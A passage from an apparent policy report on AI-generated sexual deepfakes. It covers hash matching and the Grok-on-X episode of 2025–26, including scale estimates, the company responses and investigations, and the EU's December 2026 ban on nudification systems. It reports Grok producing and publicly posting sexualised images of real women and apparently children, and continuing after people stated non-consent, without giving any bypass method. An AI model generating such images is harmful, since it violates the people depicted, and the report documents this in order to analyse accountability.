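4. take security measures to make it harder for others to copy such adverts and publish them unlawfully.

An operator that fails to do this can't use the hosting exemption to escape liability for breaking data-protection law. The court also held that these duties do not amount to general monitoring. That is hard to reconcile with practice, since a company can't find the sensitive adverts without checking all of them in some way.

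The judgment concerned a marketplace and the law that contained the hosting exemption before the DSA. Social networks also publish users' posts for profit under broad licences, so the reasoning could extend to them, but the court did not decide that. If it does, the boy in the earlier example could not simply post the fake picture of his classmate. Software would have to recognise it as sexual, and the platform would then have to establish that he was not the person shown and ask for proof of consent.

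Requiring evidence of consent before every post is published would be a large burden and could end anonymous posting for anyone who writes about their own health or sexuality. The requirement is more practical for sites that specialise in pornography, since card networks already require them to keep records of performers' identity and consent. A general platform could apply a similar check only to nude pictures of apparently real people. It would still make mistakes, but it would check for consent before publication, when doing so can prevent the harm.

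### How hash matching finds copies

Hash matching can find an altered copy of an image only if the copy's hash is close to the original's. An exact hash changes completely if someone alters even one pixel, so platforms often use perceptual hashes, which change only slightly when the image is altered slightly.

A simplified version divides a picture into 16 squares. It records a 1 for each square that is brighter than the picture's average and a 0 for each one that isn't. Suppose the platform treats two pictures as a match if their recorded values differ in at most two squares.

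| Picture | Fingerprint | Squares that differ |
|---|---|---|
| The fake that the victim reported | 1100 1110 0110 0011 | 0 |
| A compressed copy | 1100 1110 0100 0011 | 1 |
| A new fake of the same person in another pose | 0110 0011 1100 1010 | 9 |

The platform catches the compressed copy but misses the new fake, because the fingerprint records where the picture is light and dark, not who is in it. A second fake with the same pose and background might match, but a victim can't rely on that. PDQ, a widely used method that Meta developed, works the same way with 256 digits and commonly treats two pictures as a match if no more than 31 digits differ. Allowing more differences would catch more altered copies but also more unrelated pictures.

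StopNCII, a service run by the British charity SWGfL, lets adults create a fingerprint of a picture on their own device, without the picture ever leaving it. Participating companies, which include Meta, TikTok and Reddit, receive the fingerprint, look for matches and check whether the picture breaks their rules. The US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children runs a similar service for people who were under 18 in the picture, which is also called Take It Down, like the Act.

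An adult can use StopNCII to tell platforms that she did not consent, which they can't tell from the picture. This works well for someone who fears that a former partner will publish a picture she once sent him, because she can block it on participating sites before he posts it. It works less well for deepfakes, because the victim needs a copy of the fake to create the fingerprint, and she often learns that it exists only when other people have seen it.

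Qiwei and colleagues call hashing a partial solution because edited copies can get past it. The FTC encourages companies to use hashing to stop removed images from reappearing, and to share the hashes with both services, but the Act doesn't clearly require either step.

Facial recognition could find new fakes of the same person, but the platform would have to scan the faces of many uninvolved people. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (2026), a study of sexualised pictures on X, recommends ways to identify repeated targeting of the same person. Connecting reports would be less intrusive than facial recognition. If a woman reports three fakes, all from accounts that reply to her posts, the platform could restrict those accounts before a fourth appears.

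### What only a content platform can do

Model developers and app builders lose control of a picture once a user has saved it. After he posts it, the content platform is the only company that can delete the post, stop recommending it, find copies on its service and suspend his account. It may also have the records that police need to identify him. The platform can use these powers without knowing whether the picture came from Grok, a nudify app or a model running on someone's own computer.

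But the 48 hours start when the victim files a valid request, not when the picture is posted. If a boy posts a fake at 4 p.m. on Monday and his classmate reports it at noon on Tuesday, the platform can wait until noon on Thursday, 68 hours after the post. Qiwei and colleagues cite research suggesting that attention to online content peaks within 30 hours, so the platform could obey the law and still remove the picture after nearly everyone at her school had seen it.

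Removal also can't delete copies that pupils have saved or sent in encrypted chats, and it can't prevent blackmail with a picture that nobody has posted. The law can punish the blackmailer, but only someone earlier in the chain, such as the AI developer, could have stopped him from getting the picture.

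## Grok on X: one company as developer and platform

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking its chatbot, Grok, to undress women and girls in photos that other people had posted, and Grok posted the results in the same threads. X Corp. runs the network and xAI develops Grok. Both belonged to the same parent company, which SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, took over in February 2026. The same corporate group therefore decided both which images Grok could generate and which could stay on X.

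Canada's privacy regulator investigated both companies and published the fullest account of how the system worked. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026) distinguishes three ways to use Grok:

- the @Grok account, which xAI runs and which replies when a user tags it in a thread on X;
- a chat window inside X, which X Corp. provides;
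- the standalone Grok app and website, which xAI runs.

Pictures that @Grok makes in a public thread are public immediately, while those made in the chat window or the standalone app stay private unless the user shares them.

### From the edit button to the statement of 3 January

@Grok began generating pictures in March 2025 and editing existing ones about a month later. In July xAI gave it a new model, Grok Imagine, which was better at preserving the face in the original photo. This helps anyone editing a family picture, but it also makes deepfakes more convincing.

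On 23 and 24 December, X added an edit button to pictures on the network, including other people's. The button took users to the standalone Grok website, where they could alter the picture and then download it or post it on X. Harrison Dupré (2026) points out in *Live Coverage*, a running timeline of the events, that users could do this without the original poster's permission or knowledge.

The button's importance is easy to overstate. @Grok had already been able to edit pictures for about eight months, and an analysis that Harrison Dupré cites found that more and more users were getting it to undress people by 20 to 22 December, before the button existed. Most of the reported images also came from @Grok, not from the website that the button opened. The trend took off between 28 and 31 December, which may have been because the button showed many people that editing was possible, or mainly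 because everyone could see the results.

Both companies say they started investigating on 28 December. The same day, @Grok posted an apology for a sexualised picture of two young girls, but the account posts automatically, so the apology may not have been a statement by anyone at xAI. Musk's first public response, on 2 January, was a laughing emoji. The next day, he and the company said they would punish people who made illegal pictures with Grok the same way they punish people who upload them, but they announced no change to Grok itself.

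### Making and publishing in one step

Someone who makes a fake with a standalone tool has to save it, choose a site, post it and find an audience. Some people give up along the way, and the site may reject the picture under its own rules. On X, a user only had to tag @Grok under a woman's photo. The fake then appeared in the thread, where she and her followers were likely to see it.

Suppose 30 of every 100 people who make a fake then post it. Automatic posting raises that to 100, so the public sees more than three times as many fakes even if people make no more than before. People probably also make more, because each public result shows other users that the tool will make them. Harrison Dupré describes long threads in which the requests became increasingly explicit.

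Joining the two businesses also gave them an unusually simple remedy. A platform normally has to find abusive pictures among millions of posts from separate accounts, but here a single account posted them, and X's sister company ran it. xAI told the Canadian regulator that @Grok is in many ways "like any other user account on X". If so, X could have suspended it, as it presumably would have any other user who posted thousands of sexualised pictures an hour. X could also have switched off picture replies while xAI repaired the filters.

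Neither company seems to have examined the combination of Grok and X in advance. xAI's privacy assessment covered Grok in general but not @Grok, which xAI considered just another way to access the same service. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada disagreed, because publishing a picture to everyone in a thread affects the person pictured differently from showing it to one user. In the assessment, xAI rated the occasional sexualised deepfake as a low risk and did not consider that many users might make them at once.

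X had to assess its own risks under the DSA. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok as a risk. She also cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, when the chatbot had tens of millions of monthly users.

### Four estimates of scale

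Because @Grok's pictures were public, outsiders could count them. The table's hourly rates for the *New York Times* and the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a non-profit that campaigns against online abuse, are each organisation's total divided by the hours it covers.

| | Period | What it counted | Result | Per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genevieve Oh, a deepfake researcher | 24 hours, 5 to 6 January | Pictures posted by @Grok that were "sexually suggestive or nudifying" | About 6,700 an hour | 6,700 |
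| *New York Times* | Nine days from late December | Sexualised pictures of women | At least 1.8 million | 8,300 |
| CCDH | 29 December to 8 January | Sexualised pictures, including children | About 3 million | 11,400 |
| AI Forensics | 25 December to 1 January | People in minimal clothing | Over half of more than 20,000 pictures | Not estimated |

Oh's figure comes from Bloomberg Law's *Musk's Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026). She looked at every hour of one day, so her count can't show whether that day was typical. The CCDH extrapolated from a sample to eleven days, which shows the trend better, but its total depends on how representative the sample was. The *New York Times* figure is a minimum and leaves out men. Given these differences, the three hourly rates are fairly close, with the highest 1.7 times the lowest.

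The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok* reports that about 65% of the pictures were sexualised. If that figure comes from the CCDH, Grok made about 4.6 million pictures in total in those eleven days. The 65% share is consistent with AI Forensics' finding that over half of the people depicted were barely dressed.

"Sexualised" is a broad category. Many requests were for bikinis, so the CCDH's totals include pictures that are humiliating but not nude, and some of them fall outside laws on intimate images. Later accounts have often narrowed the category by mistake. International Business Times UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* calls the CCDH's 3 million pictures "explicit", and Vergnolle describes all of the roughly 23,000 pictures of children among them as CSAM. The totals also don't show who consented,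 and some people may have edited photos of themselves.

The estimates for children also use different denominators. AI Forensics judged that 2% of all pictures in its sample showed someone who looked 18 or younger. The CCDH's estimate of 23,000 pictures of children is 0.8% of its total for sexualised pictures. Both relied on judging age by appearance, which is unreliable for teenagers.

Nobody knows how many harmful deepfakes people made with Grok in private. xAI told the Canadian regulator that it had no reliable way to count those from the standalone app. The regulator took no position on the total, but noted that the companies had not denied that such deepfakes existed.

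Removal after complaints could hardly keep up with this. By 6 March, X had removed 126 posts containing NCII or CSAM after reports from users in Canada. At Oh's rate, @Grok had been posting that many sexualised pictures in just over a minute. The comparison is a little unfair because the 126 posts come from reports in one country and X also searched for such posts itself, but it shows why stopping the generator mattered more.

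### The restrictions and what tests found

xAI's first restrictions came on 8 January, eleven days after the companies started investigating. It limited picture generation through @Grok to paying subscribers. It later told the Canadian regulator that it had also stopped the account from making sexualised deepfakes of identifiable people that day.

Reports from the time contradict that. According to Harrison Dupré, who dates the paywall to 9 January, subscribers could still use Grok to undress people in pictures. WIRED found that Grok's website was still making graphic sexual pictures for free, some of them apparently of children. A paywall has some value, because payment details make users easier to identify and some impulsive users won't pay, but it also meant that the company was selling the ability to make abusive images. Liz Kendall, the UK's technology secretary, called it an insult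 that Grok still allowed this for people willing to pay, in a statement reproduced in *Ofcom launches investigation into X over Grok sexualised imagery* (North Edinburgh News).

On 14 January X announced that @Grok would no longer edit photos of real people to show them in revealing clothing, anywhere in the world. In places where it is illegal to generate pictures of real people in bikinis or underwear, X and xAI would also stop users from doing so. This second rule depends on the user's location, so it does little to protect a British woman from a user in a country without such a law.

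xAI told the Canadian regulator that it extended its protections to the chat window and the standalone app on the same day. Yet on 15 January WIRED, the investigative group Bellingcat and The Verge reported that the standalone app and website still produced photorealistic nudes of real people, even in the UK. The change may have taken time to reach everyone. However, Reuters also found Grok still sexualising people after users had told it that they did not consent, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026).

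AI Forensics has the most useful figures from before and after. By 13 and 14 January, the share of pictures showing people in minimal clothing had dropped from over half to nearly 10%. Most of this drop must have come before the 14 January announcement had much effect, so the paywall and the earlier filters probably caused much of it. The number of such pictures may have dropped even further than the share, since fewer people could use @Grok. But the figures would not include anyone who moved to the private interfaces.

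X itself made a more modest claim in March, that the changes had cut "unwanted sexual content violations by Grok" by about half, but it did not give the starting number. xAI gave no figures for the standalone app.

By June, xAI had improved its detection of children and of requests to remove or alter clothing. It had also blocked non-subscribers from the main image generator in the standalone app and begun searching social media for pictures that broke its rules.

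That month WIRED looked through hundreds of public links to Grok creations and found dozens of sexualised pictures and videos of real women, including celebrities and a politician. Grok does not show when each item was created, so some may have been older than the new filters, though others had appeared on X days before. The companies removed the material after WIRED asked about it. ChatGPT, Meta AI and Claude refused similar requests from WIRED, while Google's Gemini refused one and complied with another. Researchers told WIRED that the undressing of real people seemed to have decreased since January, and users on deepfake forums were complaining about the stricter filters.

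This suggests that xAI mostly fixed the problem that had caused the scandal. A block on undressing uploaded photos helps classmates and colleagues most, because the model has probably never learned what they look like, whereas it may be able to draw a celebrity without a photo.

xAI has also given its filters a harder job than most of its rivals have. Musk has said that Grok should allow "upper body nudity of imaginary adult humans", as an R-rated film would. A company that refuses all nudity does not need to know whether the person in a picture exists, but xAI does. Its policy lets adults make lawful erotic pictures of invented people, at the cost of more mistakes about real ones.

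The Grok case is still the best evidence of what the owner of a closed model can do once it acts. Users could not go back to the old @Grok as they had to Stable Diffusion 1.5, and within three weeks of the trend taking off, the share of barely dressed people in its images had fallen by about four-fifths. But xAI had to protect each route to the model separately, and the standalone app and an app that a Tokyo developer had built on Grok lagged behind. At Oh's rate, each day of delay added about 160,000 sexualised pictures. Nobody seems to have measured how many of the users whom Grok refused went to nudify apps instead.

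### Apple's threat and the national blocks

In January, three US senators urged Apple and Google to remove X and Grok from their app stores. *Wyden, Markey and Luján Urge Apple and Google to Remove X*, from Senator Ron Wyden's office, contrasts the companies' inaction with how quickly they had removed other apps.

Apple was already pressing the developers, or soon started to, but it kept this private until NBC News obtained its reply to the senators in April. Apple had found that X and Grok both broke its rules. According to MacTech's *Apple threatened to remove Grok from the App Store over sexualized deepfakes* (2026), which quotes the letter, Apple reviewed new versions and decided that X had "substantially resolved its violations" but Grok had not. It rejected the Grok update and warned that it could remove the app. The Next Web's *Apple secretly threatened to pull Grok from the App Store*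 reports that Apple accepted the next submission.

This is the clearest case of outside pressure changing Grok, because Apple named a condition, refused an inadequate fix and then got a further one. It is also consistent with tests in mid-January, which found more problems in the standalone app than on X. If Apple had removed the app, xAI would have lost customers, but Apple could not have stopped people from using Grok's website. Because Apple made the threat privately, outsiders could not check what it had asked for or whether the accepted version met the standard.

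Governments acted in the same weeks. India gave X 72 hours to report what it had done about obscene content. Malaysia and Indonesia blocked access on 11 January. Harrison Dupré describes this as a ban on X, though it probably covered only Grok. X announced broader restrictions three days after the blocks, but by then Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, had also opened a formal case. Because the demands overlapped, it is impossible to say which one led the company to act. Its first restrictions came before any of the blocks or formal cases in the UK, the EU, California or Canada, so publicity and the threat of action may have been enough to prompt them.

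### Who is responsible for a picture that a user requests

X and xAI argue that the user is mainly responsible. They told the Canadian regulator that they never intended Grok to make sexualised deepfakes of real people, that xAI's rules prohibited pornographic likenesses, and that they already had filters for requests and results. They said "adversarial users" deliberately got round these safeguards. They say they then removed the content they found, suspended repeat offenders and reported some to the police.

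This argument has some merit, since the user chooses the victim and writes the request, and no image editor can prevent every abuse. Other companies have had failures as well. Ding and colleagues cite WIRED's finding that people had used ChatGPT and Gemini to replace women's clothing in photos with bikinis. But the argument is most convincing when a few skilled people defeat a good filter, and much less convincing when a chatbot makes thousands of such pictures an hour for more than a week and its owner can restrict it at any time.

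The Canadian regulator rejected the argument for a similar reason. The users typed the requests, but the companies built and ran the tool, collected the photos and earned money from it. They had also chosen to put the tool on a social network where checking consent was impractical, so they could not use that difficulty as an excuse.

Other authorities have relied on different parts of the companies' business.

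| Authority | Company | Role it relies on | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | X | Platform that must assess new features | Undecided |
| Ofcom | X | Platform that must protect users from illegal content | Open, without provisional findings |
| UK Information Commissioner's Office | X and xAI | Developing and running Grok with personal data | Opened in February, no known outcome |
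| Privacy Commissioner of Canada | X and xAI | Both, as companies that use personal data | Found violations in June, still monitoring |
| California's attorney general | xAI | Developer that makes the pictures | No known outcome |
| Attorneys general of Virginia and Oregon | SpaceX and X | Both, through the design of Grok | Lawsuits filed in November |

The British case shows that it matters whether the law treats a company as a developer or a platform. The Online Safety Act covers pictures that users share with one another or find through a search service. Ofcom (2026) therefore investigated X over @Grok's public replies, but said that it could not investigate illegal pictures made by the standalone app, even though the same model can make the same picture in both places. The Act requires age checks for chatbots that publish pornography, which keep children from seeing it but don't help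 the woman depicted. Making or requesting an intimate image without consent also became a crime in the UK on 6 February, but that law is aimed at the user.

Digital Policy Alert (2026) records that Ofcom ran its own tests of X and Grok in February and March, but Ofcom seems not to have published the results. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) reports that X fixed a fault, unrelated to the Grok reports, that let some unverified accounts see pornography. In October Ofcom narrowed the case to illegal content. It can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and in serious cases it can ask a court to make advertisers or payment companies withdraw.

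The European Commission's case also treats X as a platform, but it concerns decisions made before any picture appeared. The Commission is investigating whether X assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok, and whether it sent the Commission a special risk report beforehand (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The answer may depend on whether Grok counts as part of X's service. Vergnolle argues that it does, or is at least a related system, and that a platform should not be able to leave out an integrated product by choosing the scope of its own report. If the Commission agrees, the DSA would cover a developer's model through the platform that adopts it, but would not cover a standalone chatbot.

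*EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026) reports that X already faces a €120 million fine under the DSA for other breaches, including misleading blue checkmarks, and that the US Justice Department is supporting X's attempt to overturn it.

California acted most directly against the developer. On 16 January its attorney general ordered xAI to stop creating and distributing the images. The Mendocino Voice's *California orders Elon Musk’s AI company to immediately stop sharing sexual deepfakes* (2026) reports that he relied partly on a two-week-old deepfake pornography law and credited xAI for its first restrictions. The investigation was continuing a month later, according to Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026). Acting against the developer avoids the British problem because it does not matter whether anyone shared the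 picture.

Canada has the only completed findings but the weakest powers, since its privacy commissioner can't order a company to do anything or fine it. The commissioner recommended that the companies suspend Grok Imagine until they could show that its safeguards worked. They refused, saying their new measures made this unnecessary. They did agree to provide quarterly reports and independent audits, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Privacy Commissioner of Canada investigation into the Grok chatbot and sexualized deepfakes* (2026). The audits could eventually provide a figure for how often each version of Grok fails, which has been missing since January.

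On 23 November 2026, Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX and X. The states blame Grok's design choices for the spread of NCII and CSAM on the companies' platforms, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuits allege Musk’s Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity* (2026). The states treat the generator and the network as one product, so the companies can't easily shift responsibility from one to the other. No court has yet ruled on this approach.

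As of early December, no authority seems to have fined either company over the images. The EU has since banned AI systems that undress people, and private lawsuits are under way in the US. In May, SpaceX told potential investors that it had set aside $530 million for legal liabilities linked to Grok.

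## The EU ban of December 2026 and US state laws on image generators

Ofcom could investigate the pictures that Grok posted on X but not the same pictures made in the standalone app, because its powers under British law depended on where a picture appeared. Since 2 December 2026, EU law has also covered the tool that makes the picture. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July after the Grok scandal, adds AI systems that make NCII or CSAM to the AI Act's list of banned practices. The ban can apply even if nobody shares a picture.

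### What the ban covers

The new Article 5(1)(ba) covers systems that generate or alter realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without their consent. Article 5(1)(bb) covers systems that generate or alter CSAM, including wholly synthetic material. Consent is irrelevant for CSAM, and the only exception is for people who have a legal defence under national law, such as police investigating a crime. According to the regulation's recitals, which explain the rules but don't create duties, this exception can extend to testing whether a system complies. That helps developers test for CSAM, but only in countries whose criminal law already allows it.

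The recitals define intimate parts as the genitals, pubic area, anus, exposed buttocks and exposed female breasts. A fake picture of a woman in a bikini is therefore outside the ban, and so are many of the Grok pictures that prompted it. The ban also leaves out cartoons and nude pictures of people who don't exist.

Consent must be explicit, come from the person depicted and concern that particular picture. For example, a woman who posed nude for a photographer has not thereby consented to an AI video of herself.

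Article 5(1b) exempts alterations that neither expose more of the body nor change the sexual activity shown. The recitals give changes to the background or brightness as examples. Read literally, the exemption could also cover the oldest kind of deepfake, which puts a woman's face on a performer in an existing pornographic video, because the body is no more exposed than before and the activity is the same. A court would probably reject this reading, because the exemption is limited to "manipulation" and a face swap arguably generates new material about a different person. The article would be clearer if it required the same person to appear before and after the alteration.

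### Different tests for providers and users

Many ordinary image generators can produce a nude, so Article 5(1a) narrows the ban. A provider may not put a system on the EU market, or into service there, in either of two cases:

- **Intended purpose:** the system is meant to make the prohibited material.
- **Missing safeguards:** the material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that requires no significant technical modification, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards.

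A provider can fail the safeguards test without wanting anyone to make NCII. Its safeguards must reliably prevent the material and correct misuse that the provider sees or hears about. The recitals suggest cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering requests and results, detecting abusive accounts and taking complaints. Under the recitals, such measures are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or make it sufficiently unlikely.

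Neither the article nor the recitals specify how unlikely a prohibited picture must be. Suppose a filter wrongly allows 1% of prohibited requests, and each attempt is independent. Someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of getting a picture (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). If the provider suspends accounts after five refusals, the chance falls to about 5%. This filter could be inadequate by itself but adequate with account suspensions, so a regulator would have to test the whole service.

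Whether a deployer breaks the ban depends on their purpose. A furniture company that makes adverts with a badly protected generator does not break the ban, and neither does someone who gets a nude picture by accident. Someone who deliberately gets round good safeguards does break it, even though the provider complied.

It is less clear whether the ban applies to private individuals. Alexandersson (2026), in *EU reglerar nu vad AI får skapa*, a critical article on a Swedish digital-rights site, calls making such a picture on a home computer a direct breach. But the AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional activities, so the ban applies mainly to companies. On that definition, a boy who uses AI to undress a classmate in a photo falls under national criminal law instead. The EU's 2024 directive requires countries to criminalise sharing such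 a picture, but not making one and keeping it.

### Nudify sites

A site that advertises undressing people in photos fails the intended-purpose test unless it can show that the people depicted consented. Under the recitals, a lawful version would need a reliable way to collect and prove that consent. A checkbox is not enough, because the customer ticks it rather than the person depicted. A site could ask the person in the photo to appear in a live video check, but few of its current customers could arrange that.

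An app builder can also break the ban without meaning to. The Tokyo developer who built his app on Grok would probably count as the app's provider, and not knowing what it could make would not excuse him if the result was foreseeable and the app had no adequate filter.

### Closed general-purpose generators

Services such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok have many lawful uses, so they have to meet the safeguards test. The recitals suggest that providers who keep control of a system should monitor misuse and offer a way to report it. A chatbot should not become illegal because someone gets round its safeguards once, but it might if people keep reporting the same workaround and the company doesn't fix it. In *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*, an explainer by the German news site netzpolitik.org, Köver (2026) writes that OpenAI and Google already block requests for prohibited material,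 though users can get round the blocks. According to Köver, the ban applies only to the part of a service that makes this material. A company could therefore switch off photo editing and keep the rest of its chatbot running.

Grok would probably have failed the test in early January 2026, because its owners knew about the misuse and had not yet stopped it. But a regulator would have had to exclude the bikini pictures and show that Grok also reliably made nudes. Tests of the standalone app that month suggest that it did.

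### Open-weight models that other people alter

The AI Act generally exempts systems released under free and open-source licences, but the exemption does not cover practices banned by Article 5. It is less clear whether the ban applies to a developer who publishes only model weights, because Article 5 covers AI systems, and the Act treats a model as a component that becomes a system when someone adds other parts, such as a user interface.

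Alexandersson is inconsistent about whether the ban covers distributing weights. He first writes that this is not obvious, then that uploading weights fine-tuned for undressing people is illegal. His first, more cautious claim is easier to defend. A developer who releases the weights with a working demonstration is in a weaker position than one who releases only the weights, because the demonstration is clearly a system.

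If the ban applies to open-weight developers, most of their liability will depend on the phrase "without requiring significant technical modification", which the regulation doesn't define. It could refer to how much work the user has to do or to how much the user changes the model. The two readings lead to different results for the most common kind of misuse, in which people add a LoRA, the small add-on file described earlier.

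| What the user does | Significant, judged by the work involved? | Significant, judged by the change to the model? |
|---|---|---|
| Switches off a separate safety filter | No | No |
| Adds a LoRA that someone else made | No | Probably |
| Trains a LoRA on a few dozen photos | Perhaps | Probably |
| Retrains the model on material its developer had filtered out | Yes | Yes |

Under either reading, a developer could not rely on a filter that users can switch off. If the test is the amount of work involved, developers would also be responsible for what their models do with other people's add-ons, and would need safeguards that survive fine-tuning, which are still experimental. If the test is the change to the model, developers would be responsible only for the model as released, and a company could comply while knowing that a suitable add-on would appear within days.

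The standard for adequate safeguards adds to the difficulty because it requires measures that are both state of the art and effective. A developer might use the best available methods and still not make NCII unlikely enough. A strict regulator could then conclude that nobody may release a capable image model openly. A lenient one could point to the word "reasonable" and to the recitals' statement that corrections should take account of how a system was released, including as open source. The lenient reading seems closer to what the legislators wanted, since they mentioned open releases without saying that they should stop.

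Köver thinks the rules already protect developers of open models, because anyone who deliberately alters such a model, for example by removing its safeguards, becomes responsible for the result as a new system. The AI Act explicitly says this for high-risk systems, but the new ban doesn't repeat it. Holding the person who removed a filter liable doesn't necessarily release the developer who made it so easy to remove. The developer of a model such as Stable Diffusion 1.5 could also argue that it put the model on the market years before the ban existed.

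### Sites that host models

The ban doesn't mention model hosts. It covers placing a system on the market, which in the AI Act means supplying it there for the first time in the course of a commercial activity. A host such as Civitai usually passes on what someone else has supplied. The uploader may be a hobbyist who earns nothing, so an add-on made for undressing people may have no commercial supplier.

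The ban may instead affect hosts through the DSA, as Alexandersson expects. A file that is illegal under the AI Act is illegal content, and a host that ignores a clear notice about it can lose the hosting exemption. This applies only if the file itself breaks the ban, which again depends on whether weights are a system. A complaint about a LoRA advertised for undressing people would be fairly easy to judge, but one about a general image model's safeguards would be harder.

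A host has less excuse when it runs the models itself. *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026) reports a test by AI Forensics in which seven of nine top image tools on Hugging Face undressed a woman when given a plain request. A tool that works in the visitor's browser is much more clearly a system than a file is, but it is unclear whether its provider is Hugging Face or the person who built it there.

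### Fines and enforcement

The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover. For large companies the higher figure applies, so a company with a turnover of €10 billion could have to pay €700 million. For small and medium-sized companies the lower figure applies, as Jarovsky (2026) points out in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, so a nudify operator with a turnover of €2 million risks at most €140,000. This rule makes sense for a start-up whose filter failed, but it also protects small businesses that exist only to break the law, and against those an order to withdraw the system matters more than a fine.

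The European Commission and national authorities divide enforcement. The Commission's AI Office supervises systems whose model and interface come from the same corporate group, and the Commission itself supervises those built into the largest platforms and search engines. Both of Grok's main forms, the @Grok account and the standalone app, should therefore fall to the Commission, which avoids the gap that Ofcom encountered. National authorities supervise nearly everything else, including nudify sites that use another company's model. If they ask the AI Office to act on a system it supervises, the office has up to four months to say whether it will.

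National authorities vary in how ready they are. Germany gave the job to its network regulator, and Köver reports that the regulator has received more than 40 new posts for its duties under the AI Act. Ireland's AI office, which is responsible for the European headquarters of many of the American companies, was five months old when the ban took effect. Green members of the European Parliament complained in a statement that Austria had still not named an authority (Grüne, 2026).

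Under the ban, individuals and organisations can complain to the authorities or go directly to court, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply*. On the day the ban took effect, the Commission used the DSA to ask Apple's and Google's app stores, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to stop nudify apps from spreading. It published draft guidelines on the ban the same day and will accept comments until 8 January 2027, so companies have to follow the ban before they know the Commission's final interpretation.

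### The first days

Mantzarlis (2026), in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*, reported for Indicator that nine of the ten most visited nudify sites still opened in Germany and Italy on the morning of 2 December. The sites had more than 38 million visits in October, 6.3 million of them from the EU. Indicator's figure for ten leading sites a year earlier was just over 10 million, but the two lists may contain different sites. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) adds that the tenth site, which did not open, operated under Estonian law. This fits the idea that a European ban works best on companies in Europe, but it is only one site and nobody has established why it closed.

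Mantzarlis also tested ten sites with a realistic AI-generated picture of a person who doesn't exist. None of them rejected it because of its content, eight began undressing it without payment, and six showed a nude result for free. The tests show that the sites had no filter against nudity, and the only protection he found for real people was checkboxes and warnings about consent. They don't prove that any site broke the ban, because it protects only identifiable people. Somebody would have to upload a real person's photo to prove that. Mantzarlis suggests that regulators either get full access to how the sites process pictures or create a legal way to test them with photos donated by volunteers.

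At least two of the sites sent photos to a model they labelled Qwen, an open-weight model from Alibaba. If the label is accurate, this is rare evidence of which model a nudify site uses, and regulators could ask Alibaba what safeguards the model had at release. The sites still relied on Cloudflare and Google, and Meta was running adverts for the platform behind one of them.

A regulator can't investigate and close a foreign website in a morning, so the result is weak evidence about whether the ban will eventually work. It does show that the operators felt no need to prepare, even though the regulation had been published more than four months earlier and they could have blocked European visitors with a simple settings change.

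### Objections to the ban

Before the ban was final, AlgorithmWatch, a German non-profit that studies automated systems, warned against holding open-source developers liable for every conceivable misuse by others. In Köver's summary, such liability would paralyse independent research and leave the market to the few large companies that already dominate it. The final text addresses part of the concern by requiring only reasonable safeguards and by excluding misuse that takes significant modification. Until the Commission explains that phrase, a university laboratory can't be sure what it may release, and this uncertainty is harder for a laboratory to manage than for Alibaba.

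European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of civil-liberties groups, objected to the wider package containing the ban as a rollback of digital protections. The same regulation postpones the AI Act's rules for many high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027. This is a fair complaint about what the package gives up, but it isn't a reason to think the ban itself is too broad or won't work.

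Alexandersson objects on free expression grounds, arguing that a tool can hardly determine whether the person in a photo has consented, so companies facing huge fines will block too much. He adds that governments could later extend the same controls to other content, and that users might move to less restricted models from anonymous developers abroad. He finds it most remarkable that the EU now regulates what technology can create as well as what people may spread.

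According to the recitals, the ban is narrow, since it covers only realistic pictures of identifiable people made without their consent. Companies may still develop the capability, as long as they don't release it without safeguards. This is a good answer to the claim that the ban censors art, but a weaker one to the worry about excessive blocking, because refusing all nudity is cheaper and safer for companies than telling real people from invented ones. Adults who want lawful erotic pictures will probably find fewer mainstream services willing to make them. That is a real loss, though a small one compared with the harm to someone whose classmates are passing round a fake nude of her.

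Other critics think the ban is too narrow. *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) describes a search of 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. The researchers linked 50 members, 46 of them women, to sexual deepfakes. Many of these links were indirect, such as an old search result, and the researchers found manipulated sexual pictures of eight members. But 22 members appeared on what the researchers call gateway sites, which show a politician's portrait or biography next to a link to a nudify app. Gateway sites have no AI system of their own, so the ban as written probably doesn't cover them.

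Shultz and colleagues want the ban to cover these sites and the misuse of open-weight models. They also recommend that app stores, payment companies, web hosts and domain registrars be legally required to check their customers. This would address the weakness seen in the first days. An operator abroad may ignore a European regulator, which Cloudflare, Google and Meta can't easily do.

### US state laws

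Neither the Take It Down Act nor most state laws contain an equivalent of the EU's ban on the tools. In one review of 63 state laws, only five targeted technology companies. The states that do regulate the companies behind the tools disagree about what should make a company liable.

| State | What liability depends on | Would it cover a general image generator with weak filters? |
|---|---|---|
| Arkansas | Whether the company had reasonable safeguards | Probably |
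| Tennessee | Whether the tool was designed for the purpose | Probably not |
| Texas | The developer's own intent, with limits on liability for other people's misuse | Probably not |
| Minnesota | Whether the company offers nudification | Only if having the capability counts as offering it |

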